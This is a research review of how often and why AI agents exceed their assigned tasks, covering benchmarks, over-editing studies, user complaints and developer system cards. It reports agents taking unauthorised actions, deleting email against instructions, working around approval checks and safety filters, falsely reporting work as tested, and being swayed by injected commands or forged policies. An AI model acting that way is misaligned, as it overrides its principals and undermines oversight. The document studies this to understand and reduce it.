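Seven come from the agent's surroundings, without anyone meaning harm. The agent may have information from an earlier session that looks relevant, or so much material that it loses an early detail. It may see a tempting item next to the one it should work on. For example, an agent listing overdue invoices for the controller might notice a payment in the wrong account on the same screen and move it. The proper route may take more steps than an unauthorised one. The software may have changed since somebody wrote the instructions for it, or the social situation may have changed so that an unwritten rule now applies. Finally, a person without authority may argue that an extra step is only sensible.

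The other two triggers are prompt injection attacks: a command hidden in a document, and a forged policy that appears to widen the agent's authority. They appear in 118 of the 286 tasks, so the 19.2% includes both agents manipulated by an attack and agents that overstepped without one.

Leaving out the attacks would probably raise the rate. In 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the type of pressure, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under benign pressure and 17.6% under malicious injection. All four models overstepped more often under benign pressure, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). The benchmark may understate the risk from attacks, because it uses a limited set of injected texts and a determined attacker would try many more. Still, protecting against attackers leaves most of the problem in place.

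Agents were not much less likely to take an unauthorised action when it would directly harm someone's safety, privacy or finances. In another 91 pairs comparing the two cases, the rate of unauthorised action was 17.9% with direct harm and 20.8% without, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.12). Only Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly more careful when harm would follow. Over a third of all the unauthorised runs came from tasks in which the action did no direct harm, so a safety test that checks only for damage would miss them. The controller's extra documents would fall into this group.

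### More reasoning and more questions

Giving models more time to reason made almost no difference on average to how often they exceeded their task. The rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. But GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. Both changes were statistically significant across the three harnesses combined. The effect of a higher reasoning setting therefore varies by model, and a company can't assume that it will make its assistant more restrained.

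Asking the principal looks more promising. Agents asked at least one question before completing the task in 31.8% of runs, and they overstepped in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the rest. After adjusting for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of work, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the odds of overstepping (the number of runs with overstepping divided by the number without) were 40% lower when the agent asked.

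This association doesn't establish that asking reduces overstepping, because an agent that notices a boundary may be both more likely to ask about it and less likely to cross it. The measure also counts any question asked before the end of the task, even if the agent has already overstepped. In 214 of the 313 unauthorised runs that included a question, the agent asked only after its first unauthorised action.

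Comparing the models also gives reason to doubt that asking is a strong protection by itself. Claude Sonnet 5 consulted the principal in 45.6% of its runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in only 8.3%, yet their out-of-authorization rates were similar, at 17.9% and 19.6%. And the simulated principal refused every unauthorised proposal, whereas a busy controller might approve one without thinking.

### What the three rates have in common

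The following table compares the three benchmarks, using the controller's unwanted control matrix as a test case.

| | OverEager-Bench | SNARE | AuthorizationBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | About 7,500 | 10,000 | 6,864 |
| Overall rate | 10.8% | 19.5% | 19.2% |
| What counts | A triggered trap | A triggered trap, or any unrequested change in which files exist | An action listed in the contract |
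| Who decides | A program | A program | Mainly a language model |
| Would the matrix count? | Only if a trap covers it | Yes, if saved as a file | Only if the contract lists it |

SNARE and AuthorizationBench report similar rates, but they measure different things, so the agreement is probably a coincidence. SNARE uses coding tasks with added nudges and counts stray files, while AuthorizationBench covers everyday work and counts specific actions from past incidents.

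The three studies show that current agents regularly overstep when a task gives them an opportunity, even if the request is harmless. All 59 configurations tested did so at least once. Their rates differ enough that the choice of model and harness clearly matters.

The two benchmarks from May used Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 2.5 and several versions of GLM and MiniMax. AuthorizationBench used GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3. The rates may not apply to the newer models developers have since released, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

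### Edits that nobody needed

There is more research on wider edits, nearly all of it about code. Zhu and colleagues took 400 short working functions and planted one or two small faults in each, so they knew the smallest possible repair. Half of the repairs needed a change to a single token, meaning one word or symbol of code. They then measured how much further each model's repair went:

excess = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

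C is the faulty code, G is the original correct code and M is the model's repair. The distance d is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. In a function of 100 tokens, a perfect repair might change one token, for a distance of 0.01. A repair that replaced 20 tokens would have a distance of 0.20 and an excess of 0.19.

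Working repairs changed about a fifth more of the function than necessary, with an average excess of 0.195. GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort had an excess of 0.299, more than four times that of Claude Opus 4.7. Telling the models to preserve the original code reduced the average to 0.131. More reasoning reduced the excess for some models and increased it for others, a mixed effect also seen with unauthorised actions.

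Zhu and colleagues also classified the 530 largest working repairs from five models. About 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, and 63% solved the problem from scratch instead of fixing the existing solution. The repairs changed the function's outputs or side effects in 35% of cases, and 24% added features such as plots or more polished reports. These added features are the closest equivalent to the controller's extra documents. One person checked 100 large repairs and found that 82% of the clear cases contained unnecessary edits, while the rest were legitimate alternative fixes.

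These functions are tiny, and the faults are artificial. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examined 7,660 successful attempts at larger, more realistic programming tasks by 18 models, all using GitHub's Copilot CLI. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer had. Most of the extra lines were in tests, which check that the program works. Outside the test files, the ratio was 1.09.

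To find out whether the remaining code was necessary, Goel and colleagues undid each block of changes separately and ran the task's tests again. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed. On average, 11% of the blocks in an agent's work were unneeded, compared with about 14% in the developers' work. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks, the figures were about 20% for agents and 21% for developers.

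The comparison with developers is inconclusive. Adding a stricter check of how the code behaves reversed the result, with agents doing 4.5 points worse than developers. But that check favours developers, because it also treats a block as necessary if it has the same effect as the developer's solution. The finding that 89% of the unneeded blocks change how the program behaves is more worrying, because a reviewer can't safely ignore them.

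The two studies are compatible, because a model may rewrite the surrounding function when it only has to change one symbol, yet write roughly what a developer would when the problem is substantial. The size of a change alone is therefore weak evidence of unrequested work. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Opus models, whose successful solutions were larger than the reference solutions on one benchmark and smaller on another. It recommends checking what the extra changes do before calling them out of scope.

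*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) describes an attempt to detect scope creep with two small language models as judges. The sample included only working solutions that were longer than the human one, and the models labeled 50% to 65% of them as scope creep. Because shorter solutions were left out, this range can't be read as the share of all agent work that exceeds its scope. Scope creep is hard even for people to judge, and the width of the range suggests that the two models applied the label differently.

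*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that, outside controlled tests, nearly 40% of the changes agents submitted to GitHub projects combined several tasks. Developers may have asked for some of those combinations.

### Surplus documents

There is only limited evidence on how often assistants exceed their task when writing documents. Goel and colleagues found that documentation made up 13% of the agents' extra edits in the SWE-bench Verified work they examined. The language-model judges in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* found excessive documentation in around 20% to 30% of the longer solutions. Both figures concern notes that accompany code, such as explanations of how to use a function.

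Neither shows that the user didn't want the notes. Deleting an explanation won't make a program fail its tests, so the method that Goel and colleagues use for code would classify even an essential manual as unneeded. Reviewers also sometimes want more documentation than agents provide. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, missing documentation accounted for 29.0% of the revisions to agents' work.

Nobody appears to have measured how often assistants produce extra documents in accounting, law or general office work. Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving several assistants a few hundred small requests, such as the controller's request for a one-page procedure, and counting the separate documents that come back. Deciding which of those documents the request implied would be harder. A program can detect a deleted file, but someone who does the job would have to judge whether a finance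 team would have expected the extra tab but not the certification form.

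## What do users and developers report from real use?

Evidence from real use comes mainly from online complaints and from developers' studies of how their own staff use a model. Both show that assistants go beyond their task in ordinary work, but neither shows reliably how often. Nearly all of this evidence is about actions and changes to code, with very little about extra documents.

### Complaints on Reddit

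The largest collection of complaints comes from 163,487 Reddit posts, which Mittal and colleagues used to build MANDATE, their set of 23 categories of failure. The posts date from January 2025 to June 2026 and come from eight communities that discuss AI agents and language models. The researchers read posts until they had 120 that described a failure, 15 from each community, and drew up a first list of categories. They then used a language model, GPT-5.1, to search larger samples for failures that didn't fit the list, and added six more categories to cover these. GPT-5.1 then labelled the whole collection.

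A post counted only if it described something an agent did with a task it had been given. General complaints and failures to solve a hard problem didn't count. GPT-5.1 found 4,367 qualifying posts, or 2.7% of the total, which described 6,623 separate failures. Of those failures, 498 (7.5%) were scope expansion, the sixth most common category. The most common was continuing to run without making progress (15.4%), followed by ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%).

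Four smaller categories also cover work or actions that the user may not have wanted.

| Category | What the agent does | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope expansion | Takes on work outside the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| Under-escalation | Takes a consequential step without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| Planning failure | Makes a plan that doesn't fit the task, for example by overcomplicating it | 117 | 1.8% |
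| Role boundary violation | Acts in a role that nobody gave it | 52 | 0.8% |
| Unsanctioned delegation | Launches helper agents, or gives them access, beyond what the user allowed | 42 | 0.6% |

Together the five categories make up 14.9% of the failures. That figure includes some failures that aren't unrequested work, such as plans that leave something out, and it omits some unrequested work that is in categories outside the table. In one short scenario that the researchers prepared from real posts, a user tells a coding agent to fix exactly two errors and touch nothing else. The agent rewrites large parts of the app and renames its components, and the user ends up rolling back half the changes and redoing the fix by hand. These are clearly wider edits, but the researchers use the scenario to illustrate an ignored instruction, because the user had forbidden the extra changes. If the controller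 had told her assistant to write one page and no other documents, her complaint could have ended up in that category too.

GPT-5.1 also missed some failures. Two of the researchers labelled 95 posts without seeing GPT-5.1's labels. Averaged across the categories, 95% of GPT-5.1's labels were correct, but it found only 66% of the failures that the researchers had found. It may have missed an even larger proportion in the full collection, because the researchers had picked 70 of the 95 posts from those it had already flagged. The other 25 were a random sample, which would probably contain at most one failure if about 2.7% of posts describe one. The check is therefore good evidence that the flagged posts describe real failures, but weak evidence about how many GPT-5.1 missed.

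### Why 7.5% is not a failure rate

The 7.5% is a share of complaints, and it can't be converted into a failure rate because nobody knows how many tasks people gave their agents. The share also depends on which failures people write about. Suppose that in 10,000 tasks, agents add an unwanted document 500 times and delete an important file five times. If 1% of the people who get an unwanted document post about it, and everyone who loses a file does, there will be five posts about each. The two failures will look equally common, although unwanted documents were 100 times as frequent.

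In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, reported that the agent OpenClaw had started deleting her email without permission. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. The agent had acted when she had asked only for suggestions, and had also broken an explicit instruction. Her account is good evidence that this can happen, even to someone who works on AI safety, but it doesn't show how often. People are particularly likely to share dramatic incidents, and she probably wouldn't have posted if the agent had only written an unnecessary report on her inbox.

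The mix of communities also affects the figures. The community for Claude users supplied 28% of all posts but 46% of those that described a failure. A community for people who run models on their own computers supplied 30% of all posts but only 13% of those that described a failure. A post in the Claude community was nearly four times as likely to describe a failure as a post in the other. The two communities discuss different things, so this difference doesn't mean that Claude behaves worse. A post comparing graphics cards, for example, doesn't involve an agent.

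For office work, the most serious limitation is that programmers dominate the collection. Mittal and colleagues looked for communities devoted to writing and administrative work, but those they found had fewer than 100 members and were largely inactive. An accountant who received three unwanted control documents would be unlikely to post about them in any of the eight communities, so we can learn almost nothing from a lack of such complaints.

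The posts are more useful as a record of what can go wrong. They cover many products and kinds of request, and they include failures that a benchmark designer might never have thought of.

### What experienced users report

To estimate how common each failure is, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users of AI agents in July and August 2026. Participants first described a time when an agent had let them down. Each then read short scenarios illustrating five of the 23 categories and said whether they had experienced each kind of failure.

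People often didn't recall failures they had experienced until they read descriptions of them. Only 36 of the 73 people recalled a specific incident that qualified as a failure of delegation, and those incidents covered just 14 categories. After people read scenarios, every category was familiar to at least one of them. For example, 13 of 16 raters had experienced an agent that responded to criticism with excessive flattery or apology, but nobody had mentioned this unprompted. It accounted for only 1.3% of the failures reported on Reddit.

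The order of the categories on Reddit had almost no relation to their order in the survey (the rank correlation was 0.03, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation). Some of this mismatch may be noise, because only 14 to 17 people rated each category. If 8 out of 16 people have experienced a failure, the true share among similar users could plausibly be between about 25% and 75%. Still, the result doesn't support using the Reddit shares to measure how common each failure is.

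The survey allows only a rough estimate of how common scope expansion is. The three least common failures were exposing private information (1 of 14 raters), gaming a measure of success (4 of 17) and bypassing security controls (5 of 17, or 29%). Scope expansion wasn't among these, so probably at least 29% of the people who rated it had experienced it.

The researchers also don't single out scope expansion as significantly more or less serious than the other failures. Bypassing security controls and exposing information averaged just over 4 on a five-point scale of seriousness, while asking for unnecessary confirmation averaged 1.9. Scope expansion presumably lies somewhere between, perhaps near the midpoint of 3, labelled "moderately serious".

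The low score for unnecessary confirmation suggests that users would forgive an assistant that offers an addition and waits for an answer. But participants judged one kind of failure at a time, and they might be less forgiving of an assistant that interrupted them ten times a day.

Participants expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice. Several failures similar to scope expansion were both serious and hard to notice, including taking a consequential step without asking and launching helper agents without permission. People were more likely to say they had experienced a failure if it was easy to notice, so the survey may underestimate how often assistants take extra actions that users don't see.

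Users can easily see extra documents but may not realize they are extra. The controller can see that her assistant has produced a certification form, but she may assume that a reconciliation procedure needs one. If so, she would answer "no" to a survey asking whether her assistant had done more than she asked, even though it had.

People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious, by 0.6 points on average, than people who hadn't but thought it plausible. The difference may mean that these failures sound worse than they are, or it may arise because people with experience rated their most recent incident, while the others imagined the failure happening to them. The researchers also recruited only people who use agents regularly, which excluded anyone who had given up on agents after losing something important.

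People can also rate a failure as mild when it caused them a fair amount of trouble. One participant threw away all the agent's changes and redid a small fix by hand, but called the failure only "slightly serious" and was somewhat likely to delegate again. Afterwards, this person stated the limits of each task explicitly and checked every change instead of trusting the agent's summary. Changing the instructions was the most common long-term response across all the categories, at 36% of the measures people described. For failures involving an agent's autonomy, people tended to propose tighter permissions.

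About 45% of the participants were software engineers and another 32% worked in research. Many also used agents outside programming, 71% for writing and editing and 55% for administrative tasks. The survey therefore covers more office work than the Reddit posts do, but it had no separate question about extra documents.

### What Anthropic found in its own use

AI companies can examine complete records of how people use their models, including sessions that nobody complained about. They publish some of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 in May and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and most of the behavioural tests used Mythos 5. Anthropic has since released newer models.

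For the June card, Anthropic examined 886 day-to-day uses of a nearly finished version of the model by its own staff. The purpose was to find out where the model fell short of a human researcher. Claude searched the transcripts for problems that were clear and seemed fixable, and for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make. Anthropic then grouped the problems and published examples from five groups:

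- stating an unchecked guess as fact (41 of 886, or 4.6%)
- reporting work as finished or tested when it wasn't (16, or 1.8%)
- working around a block instead of stopping (9, or 1.0%)
- ignoring an explicit instruction or required step (4, or 0.5%)
- inventing important details (3, or 0.3%)

None of these is scope expansion as such, though working around a block comes closest. In one session, a code change needed two people's approval because an AI agent had written it. Claude planned to relabel the change as the user's own work so that it would need only one approval, but a permission check stopped Claude.

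The model may also have exceeded its task in the other sessions. Anthropic chose the five examples partly for their severity and gave figures only for the groups they came from. The search was also designed to find blunders, so it could easily miss the kind of surplus work that the controller received. A reviewer might not consider a well-written design document a mistake, even if nobody requested it.

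Automated monitoring covers far more of Anthropic's internal use, though it includes test runs as well as ordinary work. In less than 0.01% of Mythos 5's monitored responses, Anthropic found the model interpreting a person's instructions as giving more permission than they did. For example, someone asked it to publish a document as a web page, and it also tried, without authorisation, to overwrite a separate source file. When a safety filter blocked this, the model reasoned that the request had covered that file too, though "less explicitly".

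The figure of 0.01% sounds negligible, but it refers to single responses, and a long session can contain hundreds of them. If each response had a 0.01% chance of containing this fault, the chance of at least one in a session of 200 responses would be

1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.02

or about 2%. The calculation assumes that the faults are independent, which they probably aren't, and 0.01% is an upper limit. On the other hand, the examples in this category arose after a filter had blocked a command. An assistant that quietly adds three documents to a folder is unlikely to trigger such a filter, so this kind of monitoring would probably overlook it.

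### Which models overstep more

Anthropic's records are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often any of them oversteps. For one comparison, Anthropic collected real coding sessions in which a Claude model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or altering a live database. It cut off each session just before the destructive step and had different models continue for up to eight actions. Another Claude model simulated most of the computer's responses, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored the results from 0 to 10 on several scales, including scope creep.

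Mythos 5 was somewhat more prone to scope creep than the earlier Mythos Preview, and it exceeded Opus 4.8 by a wider margin. Its destructive actions also tended to have wider effects, such as changing a shared database instead of code on one person's computer. These differences were statistically significant. Every test began with a session that had already gone wrong, so the scores don't measure how often these problems occur in ordinary work. Anthropic adds that destructive behaviour remained rare, with 1–2% of sessions flagged. That figure excludes unrequested work that did no damage.

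Opus 4.8, released less than two weeks earlier, had done clearly better than Opus 4.7 on "reckless tool-use", meaning consequential actions that go beyond the request and could be hard to reverse. Anthropic measured this, among other things, in about 2,600 simulated sessions in which another model tried to draw out bad behaviour.

People who tried Opus 4.8 before its release had a more mixed impression. Some reported that it deleted files when the need to do so was debatable. Others found it too hesitant because it stopped early or asked needless questions, and it occasionally told users to go to bed. Anthropic gives no counts for these reports, so we can't tell which problem was more common. They do suggest that one model can be too forward in some tasks and too timid in others, so a single label such as "overeager" is less informative than it looks.

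Anthropic also tests what it calls overeager behaviour when a model operates ordinary software through the screen. The researchers make a standard task impossible, for instance by asking the model to label an entry that is missing from a list of software problems. The model should report the problem and wait, but an overeager model invents the entry and labels it without telling the user. Opus 4.8 was overeager less often than any earlier Claude model, and instructions discouraging the behaviour reduced it further. The test covers only part of the problem, because inventing a missing entry is closer to faking success than to adding work, and Anthropic labels the results as a rate of reward hacking.

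Newer Claude models, like newer OpenAI models, are not consistently better or worse than older ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 in "self-initiated risky behavior" but was less well aligned overall than the company's more capable recent models.

All these results come from Anthropic's assessments of its own products, and Claude models did much of the searching and scoring. Anthropic has an interest in favourable findings, so its admission that Mythos 5 had become worse in this respect is more convincing than a claim of improvement would be. The staff whose sessions it studied are also unusual users, because they build AI systems, know how to give an agent precise instructions, and can often tell at once when it has done something odd. The controller might give a vaguer request and take longer to notice the extra work.

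Even with a complete record, a reviewer may not be able to tell whether extra work was unwanted. In Anthropic's example of a typical session, an engineer asked Claude to run a script that would translate a set of test questions into six languages. Claude fixed a login problem and produced the translations, then prepared a change to the shared code and updated the documentation. Along the way, it overwrote something that another Claude session had saved. Anthropic called the session largely successful but criticised the overwriting and a false claim that the final code had been tested. It didn't say whether the engineer had asked for the code change or the documentation update, so a reviewer can't tell whether Claude went beyond its task.

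## Why do assistants add work nobody requested?

Five causes are plausible, and several could operate at once. Requests don't state their scope, training can favour fuller answers, tests of success often don't account for surplus work, professional documents tend to come in sets, and product instructions may require an assistant to keep going without asking. The evidence for these causes is uneven. Most of it concerns actions, or the length and content of single answers, so applying it to the controller's separate control documents requires further inference.

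### Requests leave the scope unstated

A short request forces the assistant to guess what else the person wants. That doesn't explain why it so often guesses too much instead of too little. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *OverAct*, suggest that the two mistakes have different costs. (They are a different team from the one behind AuthorizationBench.)

Suppose an agent is deciding whether to use a tool, such as one that looks up a savings balance. Let p be the probability that the request needs the tool, m the cost of missing a needed tool, and e the cost of using an unnecessary one. Skipping the tool has an expected cost of p × m, and using it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × e. Using it is therefore the cheaper choice when

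p > e / (m + e)

If omitting a wanted item is nine times as bad as adding an unwanted one, the threshold for including an item is a 1/10 chance that the user wants it. The controller's assistant would therefore write a control matrix whenever it put the chance that she wanted one above 10%. Many extras exceed this threshold when a request is vague, but a precise request brings the chance close to zero for most of them.

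The researchers offer this as a way to interpret behaviour, and don't claim that models actually perform the calculation. But they did test its predictions on seven models. They wrote 240 requests in areas such as banking and healthcare, each in a precise, a moderate and a vague version. The three versions differed only in wording and needed the same tools. A program divided the number of tools the agent called by the number the request needed.

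The models called almost exactly the tools they needed when requests were precise, and 2.7 times as many when requests were vague. This is good experimental evidence that vague wording causes agents to do more, and it agrees with the smaller test in which Qu and colleagues removed the statement of what an agent was allowed to do. AuthorizationBench also includes vague scope among its sources of pressure, but doesn't report a separate rate for it.

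The figure of 2.7 depends on a very strict standard. Under the benchmark, the request "Give me an update on my finances" authorises only a look at the checking account balance. One agent also fetched the savings balance, recent transactions, cards and account details, which gave it a ratio of 5. Many customers would have wanted at least the savings balance. People judged 340 of the surplus calls as if they had made the requests themselves. They considered 93% of the calls unwanted when the request was precise, but only 64% when it was vague. So vague requests lead to a lot of unwanted work, though less than the figure of 2.7 suggests.

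Half of the surplus tool calls fetched more information on the same subject as the request, and agents were more likely to call a tool unnecessarily when its description was closer to the request. Giving an agent more tools increased the number of surplus calls until it had about 24 tools. Beyond that, most of the added tools were unrelated to the request, and the number of surplus calls levelled off.

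Misunderstanding the main request also doesn't seem to explain why the models fetched related information. Instructing them to restate the request in a sentence before acting made no difference on average (a ratio of 1.74, compared with 1.72 without the instruction).

All of this concerns looking up private data. A test of whether assistants produce extra documents could vary the wording of the request in the same way, from "a one-page bank reconciliation procedure and nothing else" to "something on bank reconciliations".

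### Training can favour fuller answers

If leaving work out has worse consequences for an assistant than adding extra work, training is an obvious possible source of that difference. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually train it further on scored answers. The model writes several answers to a request, a person or program scores them, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. Anything that raises the score becomes more common, whether or not the user wanted it.

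Suppose a human rater compares two answers to the controller's request. One is a satisfactory page, and the other is the same page with a control matrix and a testing plan. The rater may take the extra documents as a sign of thoroughness, and doesn't have to review them with an auditor or keep them up to date. That work falls to the controller, who doesn't score the answers.

Developers can't ask people to score every answer, so they often train a reward model to predict which answers people would prefer. A reward model is a language model that outputs a score instead of text. If the preferred answers in its training data tend to be longer, it can learn to give longer answers higher scores even when they are no better. The assistant is then trained to get high scores, so it can learn to write longer answers.

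Researchers knew about this problem before 2025. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 work that linked reward models' scores to answer length and found that models became wordier after training. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites a 2023 study that found a preference for longer answers in AI judges, language models that grade other models' answers. It also cites a 2024 finding that fake references and rich formatting sway both human and AI judges. A neat table of risks and controls could plausibly have a similar effect.

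Reward models still tend to give longer answers higher scores. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of about 0.27, 0.30 and 0.37 between answer length and score on a standard test of reward models, even though developers had trained some of the models to avoid length bias. An attempted correction raised the highest correlation to 0.44. These correlations don't measure bias alone, because a longer answer is sometimes better.

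AI judges have a related weakness. They can look competent while mostly rewarding the more informative answer. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges that compare two answers about an image. In the original data, the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of cases, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, the judges' accuracy fell to slightly above chance. These results are close to those of a judge that ignored the image and always picked the more informative answer, which would score 68% on the original data and 50% on the changed data. The test didn't involve office documents.

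A judge's preferences matter much more when developers use its scores to train a model. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) warns that the model can then learn to exploit those preferences instead of improving its answers.

Developers could simply penalise length, but this can cause other problems. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the score

reward − λ × (tokens / 100)

where a token is a word or part of a word. With λ set to 4, every additional 100 tokens cost the model four points. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, its confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. The researchers also reviewed 30 published attempts to remove biases of this kind, and none reported enough evidence to show that it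 had removed a bias without shifting the problem elsewhere.

### How a checklist can reward additions

Developers increasingly use checklists to train models on tasks that have no single right answer. A judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the score is usually a weighted sum:

score = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. (Some checklists also subtract points for faults.)

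A checklist for the controller's procedure might have ten equally weighted criteria, five about the reconciliation itself and five about whether the answer mentions risks, control owners, testing, certification and record-keeping. A good one-page procedure would score 0.5. Adding the surplus documents could raise this to 0.9 or more. With those documents, an answer that failed to explain how to investigate a difference, which is the main purpose of a reconciliation, would still score 0.8.

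Real checklists mostly reward answers for what they include. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) classified 12,956 criteria from medical and scientific checklists. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something made up 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check whether the content is true or that something undesirable is absent made up 8.6%. The split was less extreme in HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with checklists written by doctors, at 76.1% and 22.5%.

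The same researchers trained a small Qwen model on such checklists and compared it with the original. In the medical test, judges who used the checklist preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the prompts, while judges from the same panel who didn't use it preferred the original on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.10 lower for relevance. It also made more incorrect claims. The researchers suspect the emphasis on including things was responsible, but they describe this evidence as correlational.

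*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes closer to showing cause and effect, because it changed only how the criteria were combined. With an ordinary weighted sum, training raised a small model's coverage of the medical checklists from 26.6 to 32.1, but lowered its score from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that doctors had written to test whether an answer was appropriate. Its answers also became four times as long. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

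The researchers then grouped related criteria so that an answer earned points only if it met all the criteria in a group. This recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none. So adding up weighted points caused only part of the loss, and excessive length by itself was not the main problem.

They also found the incentive before any training, by editing answers to 300 medical cases and scoring them again. Naming one more specific item, without discussing it, raised the score by 7.3 points. Recommending a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. These last two effects were negligible, since rephrasing an answer changed the score by about one point. Training on this score would therefore reward a model for mentioning more things and barely penalize it for leaving out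 the most important advice.

The results are less clear for other kinds of work. AI judges that saw no checklist preferred the untrained model in medicine, but in creative and practical writing they almost always preferred the trained one. Checklist training may do less harm in writing, which is closer to what the controller wanted, or the judges may like fuller answers.

These experiments used small, openly available models, and commercial developers may train theirs differently. Some evaluations of leading models now penalise longer answers on HealthBench, so developers are aware of the problem. The experiments also measured surplus content within a single answer, but "advice nobody asked for", as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* puts it, is much closer to the controller's extra documents than wordiness is.

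### Tests of success ignore the surplus

A checklist can reward additions, but many tests don't detect them. If a test checks only that invoices are sorted, an agent that sorts them and also emails the customers gets full marks. Developers who use such tests to choose between versions of a model have no reason to reject the one that sends the emails.

Success scores miss this behaviour. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent could destroy a live system's credentials and still pass the standard coding benchmarks in full. *Visual Authority Drift* (2026) examines agents that choose permissions on a screen. With a neutral layout, the model Qwen3.5-9B granted the correct permission 72% of the time. When the layout highlighted and preselected a broader permission, this fell to 12%, yet the model completed 100% of its tasks.

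Even a measure designed for research on overreach can fail to penalize extra work when used alone. In OverAct, Zhang and colleagues measure completion as the share of necessary tools that the agent called, so an agent that called every available tool would score 100%. GLM-5.2 had the highest completion score, 98%, but called nearly twice as many tools as it needed. DeepSeek-v3 made the fewest surplus calls but called only 80% of the necessary tools. The researchers therefore report surplus calls alongside completion.

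It is much less certain that these tests have made assistants more inclined to overstep. If developers' pursuit of high completion rates were a major cause, one might expect the models and harnesses that complete more tasks to overstep more. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.00 between completion and overstepping in AuthorizationBench. The configurations that overstepped least and most both completed at least 93% of their tasks. With only four models, this is weak evidence against that explanation, but it suggests that tests that ignore surplus work do more to let the habit persist than to create it.

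Some tests penalize unnecessary work. *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (Ding and colleagues, 2026) introduced CNFinBench, which evaluates models on financial work. One of its five-point scales, "Output Control and Non-Redundancy", gives three points to an answer with one or two unnecessary steps. By contrast, the *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) can give full marks to a correct and reasonable step even if it isn't the most efficient.

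CNFinBench also shows that models sometimes do too little. When they had to break a financial goal into steps, they tended to merge steps and leave out intermediate ones. But the benchmark could hardly have detected the controller's problem, because it limited most answers to 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words, which is too short to add a control matrix, a testing plan and a certification form.

### Professional documents come in sets

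None of these causes explains why the controller's assistant added control documents in particular. Thoroughness alone could have led it to add a cash forecast instead.

Assistants may add unrequested work because they have learned which documents tend to appear together. A language model first learns by predicting text, and in that text a reconciliation procedure may often appear near a risk and control matrix, a testing plan and a certification form. Much of the public material on reconciliations probably comes from guides and templates for listed companies, since small firms rarely publish their procedures. A request for one of these documents could therefore lead the model to produce the others.

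No direct evidence supports this hypothesis. The tool experiments offer some indirect support, because the surplus calls stayed close to the subject of the request. Models from different companies also tended to add the same calls. The average overlap between two models' surplus calls was 0.76, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical choices. Similar training text could produce this agreement, but so could the request itself, since each agent had only six tools to choose from.

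The hypothesis makes different predictions from the reward explanation. If models add documents because those documents appear together in the training text, a model should add a control matrix to a reconciliation procedure more often than to an equally formal document that normally stands alone, such as a letter of reference. It should do so even before it is trained on scored answers. If the scoring is responsible, extra documents should become more common during that training, and they needn't belong to a recognisable set. Both explanations could be true. A model could learn from the text which documents go together, and the scoring could then encourage it to produce the whole set.

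The controller might need a different instruction depending on the cause. If the assistant adds documents to seem thorough, asking it to be brief might work. But if it associates reconciliations with listed companies, it might write a brief procedure that still assumes quarterly certification, unless she tells it what kind of company she works for.

### Instructions to keep going

A business that builds a product on a model usually gives the model standing instructions. One might be to finish the job without stopping to ask questions, which is sensible for a task that runs overnight. In the controller's case, that instruction would prevent the assistant from asking her whether she wanted the extra documents, which is the easiest way to find out.

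Developers have reasons to discourage questions. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec warns against making users confirm trivial steps, and some early users of Claude Opus 4.8 complained that it asked unnecessary questions. But neither fact shows that telling agents to persist makes them overstep, and the available evidence for this is indirect.

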